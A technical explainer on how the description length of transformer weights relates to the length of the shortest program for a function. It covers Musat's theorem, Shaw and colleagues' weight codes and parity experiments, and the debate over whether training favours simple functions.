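The theorem covers looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly until an output signals them to stop. Their weights have constant precision, so each one is a multiple of a fixed step δ, up to a fixed maximum size. The weight norm raised to a power p is the sum of the weights' absolute values, each raised to that power. With p = 2, this is the sum of squares that weight decay usually penalizes. Since every non-zero weight has a size between δ and the maximum, the sum is within a constant factor of the number of non-zero weights. Without the limit on precision, one small weight could store any program and the theorem would fail.

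Musat proves that the smallest such sum for a network that computes a function f approaches

δ^p × K(f) / log₂ K(f)

as K(f), the length of the shortest program for f, increases. With δ = 1, a function with a million-bit program would need about 50,000 non-zero weights by this formula.

A network can have fewer non-zero weights than its program has bits because the position of each weight also carries information. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix with a single 1 in each row and column can record the order of 1,000 items. There are 1,000! possible orders, so the positions of the 1,000 non-zero weights hold about 8,529 bits.

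The first of the proof's two directions turns a network into a program. Suppose a network computing f has W non-zero weights. After removing the neurons that receive no input, one can go through the matrices row by row and record each non-zero weight's column and value. The column takes about log₂ W bits and the value only a few. Adding a fixed simulator gives a program for f that is about W log₂ W bits long. Since no program for f is shorter than K(f), W must be at least about K(f)/log₂ K(f).

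The second direction turns a program of n bits into a network:

1. Encode the program in the positions of the non-zero entries of a square matrix. The matrix has about n/(log₂ n)² rows, and every entry is either 0 or δ.
2. Add a circuit that reads the matrix one entry at a time. It uses two counters, each of which is a list with a single 1. Multiplying the matrix by the column counter picks out one column. Adding the row counter, subtracting a threshold and setting negative values to zero then leaves only the entry in the current row.
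3. Write the entries into the transformer's context, where a fixed interpreter decodes the program and runs it.

The reading circuit needs a number of weights proportional to the number of rows, and the interpreter needs a constant number. Both become negligible compared with the stored program as n increases.

The description gap is small for the smallest network that computes f, because W log₂ W is close to K(f). A large gap measures how many more bits a network's weights take than those of the smallest network for the same function.

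The gap closes only under a code that exploits the zeros. With a program of one million bits, the formulas in the proof give a matrix with 2,518 rows and columns, of which about 375,000 entries are non-zero:

| Description | Bits |
|---|---|
| All entries of the matrix, at 32 bits each | 203 million |
| All entries of the matrix, at one bit each | 6.3 million |
| Positions of the non-zero entries | 2.1 million |
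| The program | 1 million |

As programs get longer, the third row approaches the fourth, but the first two grow almost as fast as the square of the program's length. Someone who multiplied the number of weights by the bits per weight would conclude that the gap was widening. The limit also takes effect slowly. In this example, 375,000 is more than seven times the 50,000 that the formula gives.

The theorem implies little about most of the networks in the earlier cases. For a program as short as `(a+b)%113`, the interpreter would account for nearly all the weights. The addition network also has a fixed number of layers, whereas the proof needs a loop that can run as long as the program requires.

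The theorem also does not show that training finds the smallest weights. Musat proves that minimizing prediction error plus a suitable penalty on the norm would, in the limit, compress the training data as well as any program could. This result holds for the exact minimum, but ordinary training may stop far from it.

An earlier version of the paper also concluded that weight decay corresponds to a preference for short programs across all possible outputs. The revised version reports partial results against this. As networks with independently drawn random weights get wider, either almost none have a small norm or almost none ever produce any output. So the smallest weights can track program length even if random weights show no useful preference for short programs.

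### A code that charges for the program

Musat's theorem concerns the number of weights, whereas Shaw and colleagues look for a code that describes the weights in a sensible number of bits. They add the bits needed to describe the weights to the bits needed to correct the network's predictions. They prove that, for some codes, the lowest total approaches the lowest that any program could achieve, up to a constant, as the network gets more layers and more room for its input.

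Their proof uses ALTA to compile an interpreter for a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. The program it interprets is placed before the input as extra tokens, each with one weight that stores a bit of the program as 1 or −1. The number of layers limits the program's running time, and the number of extra tokens limits its length.

The code describes the weights with a probability distribution that has narrow peaks at 1 and −1. Choosing between two equally likely peaks takes one bit, so a program of z bits takes z bits to encode. Unused tokens add no bits because their weights can take any value. The interpreter adds a constant number of bits.

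Ordinary weight decay implies a single broad peak centred on zero, which is less efficient. By Shaw and colleagues' formula for this case, storing one bit so that the network reads it correctly 99.9% of the time takes about 1.7 bits.

They also work out how the guarantee weakens when the code lacks certain features. In the table below, S is the maximum program length and T is the maximum number of steps. The example has a 1,000-bit program, room for a million bits, and 32 bits for each unrounded weight. It leaves out the constant term for the interpreter.

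| Features of the code | Limit on the length | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rounded weights, adjustable program length, shared layers | z + log₂ S | 1,020 bits |
| No rounding | Proportional to z, plus log₂ S | 32,020 bits |
| No rounding or adjustable length | Proportional to S | 32 million bits |
| None of the three | Proportional to S, plus a term proportional to T | 32 million bits, plus a copy of the interpreter for every layer |

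The program is the same in every row, so the code alone can change the gap from 20 bits to more than 30 million. Rounding saves the bits that would encode precision the program doesn't use. An adjustable length saves the bits that would encode empty space on the tape, but adds log₂ S bits to state the length. With shared layers, the code describes the interpreter only once.

Where the program is stored also matters. Shaw and colleagues describe another design that stores it in the MLP layers, where the number of weights grows with the square of the program's length. Low-rank factoring doesn't shorten the description of these matrices much, because their rank grows with the program's length. Musat's matrix has almost as many entries, but it has a short description because few of them are non-zero.

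### The parity experiment

Shaw and colleagues tested a practical version of their code on the parity task, using transformers with 42 layers and a 128-dimensional stream. They trained on 100,000 strings of up to 20 symbols and tested on strings of 21 to 40 symbols.

| Starting weights | What training rewards | Bits for the weights | Training accuracy | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
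| Random | Correct answers | Not measured | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Correct answers and a short code | 2.8 million | 100% | 60.4% |
| Compiled | Correct answers and a short code | 870 | 100% | 100% |

The compiled network processes the string one symbol per layer, without the Turing machine interpreter, and flips a running bit at each 1, so 42 layers are enough for 40 symbols. The 870 bits exclude the architecture and the description of the peaks, but are still about 14 times the length of the Python program `sum(t)%2`, which takes 64 bits.

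Optimization clearly failed for the second network. A list of the training answers takes only 100,000 bits, so a network that ignored its input and guessed would have had a total description length far below the 2.8 million bits that training reached.

The two networks compute different functions, so the difference between 870 and 2.8 million bits is not a description gap. On the longer strings, the compiled network computes parity and the trained one disagrees with it about 40% of the time. Correcting the parity program to match the trained network's answers there would take about 0.97 bits per string, while listing the answers directly takes one bit. The parity program is therefore almost no help in describing what the trained network does on those strings, and the shortest program for the trained network's behaviour is unknown.

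A smaller experiment in the same paper allows a fairer comparison. Its networks have 148 weights and only have to repeat four bits, so there are 16 possible inputs. The solution with the lowest total loss found from a random start needed 224 bits for its weights, while the hand-set solution needed 99. Both networks were right on every input. The trained weights therefore took about 2.3 times as many bits as the hand-set ones, compared with more than 3,000 times in the parity experiment. Results from networks this small are weak evidence about the ratio in larger ones, but they suggest a cause of the gap. During training, the distribution describing the weights merged into a single broad peak, while the hand-set solution has several narrow ones.

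### Does training favour simple functions?

Many researchers suspect that neural networks generalize because training favours simple functions. *Deep learning as program synthesis* presents a strong form of this idea, in which learning resembles reconstructing the program that produced the observations, with a preference for simple programs. Description gaps seem hard to reconcile with this view, because if simplicity means a short list of weights, the modular addition network is 83 times as complex as the table, when it should be simpler.

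One response is that measures based on weights are misleading. DeMoss and colleagues argue against using the number of parameters or the total norm to measure complexity. The number of parameters fails because it stays the same as a network goes from memorizing its training pairs to learning to add. The norm can fail too. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments by Abudy and colleagues in which penalties on the size of the weights pushed recurrent networks away from perfect solutions, while a penalty on description length did not. On this reading, the length of the addition network's weights is not evidence against a preference for simple functions, and one should look at the function itself.

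But how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language can decide the answer. In the 19-number example, most people would guess that the function is f(x) = x. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9, taken modulo 19, fits the same three observations but gives 9 for an input of 0. Each function belongs to a family of 361 similar ones, so family size doesn't favour either. Low degree isn't a reliable guide to simplicity, since rounding down to a multiple of ten is simple but has no simple polynomial.

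One proposal is to measure the length of a program relative to the information already available. For someone who owns the play, for instance, "text of Hamlet" is a sufficient description. This makes the choice of description language explicit, but someone still has to choose one. A claim that training favours simple functions is therefore testable only if researchers fix the language before looking at what the network learned.

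The other response is that weights are a good place to look for simplicity, but the usual codes are too crude. The results of Musat and of Shaw and colleagues support this in principle, because under a suitable code the best weights for a function are about as long as its program.

Bushnaq (2025), in *From SLT to AIT*, measures a network's description length without having to find the best weights. The measure is based on the share of all allowed weight settings that produce nearly the same outputs as the network on every input. If the share is one in 1,024, the description length is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. Rotating the residual stream adds nothing to this length, because the rotated versions all count towards the same share.

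Bushnaq uses this length to prove a bound on the error of an ideal learner that averages the predictions of all weight settings, giving more influence to those that have predicted well so far. The learner's total error exceeds that of any particular setting by at most the setting's description length, plus an allowance for the approximation. The bound holds even if later inputs are very different from earlier ones. Ordinary training doesn't average over weight settings, so the bound doesn't automatically apply to it.

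Whether this length agrees with program length is an open question. Bushnaq expects that a learner based on programs could do nearly as well as one based on networks, but thinks the reverse is probably false for some architectures. For example, a family of polynomials fits the proof's definition of a network but can't run arbitrary programs.

If a network can run any program, a shorter program leaves more weights free to vary, so it takes up a larger share of the possible weight settings. According to the discussion of *Proof idea SLT to AIT*, an earlier sketch of the argument, this gives only an upper limit, because a network may be able to compute a function in a way that fixes fewer weights than simulating a machine that runs its program.

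The evidence from trained networks is mixed. For parity, the long code was a correct warning that the network had not learned the simple rule. For modular addition, the network had learned the rule, yet after DeMoss and colleagues' general-purpose compression it was still more than twice as long as its table of answers. Swaroop's description of a similar network was shorter than its table, but only because he already knew that the weights roughly follow cosines. A stronger test of the second response would be whether a code can make a trained network shorter than its table without knowledge of the task.
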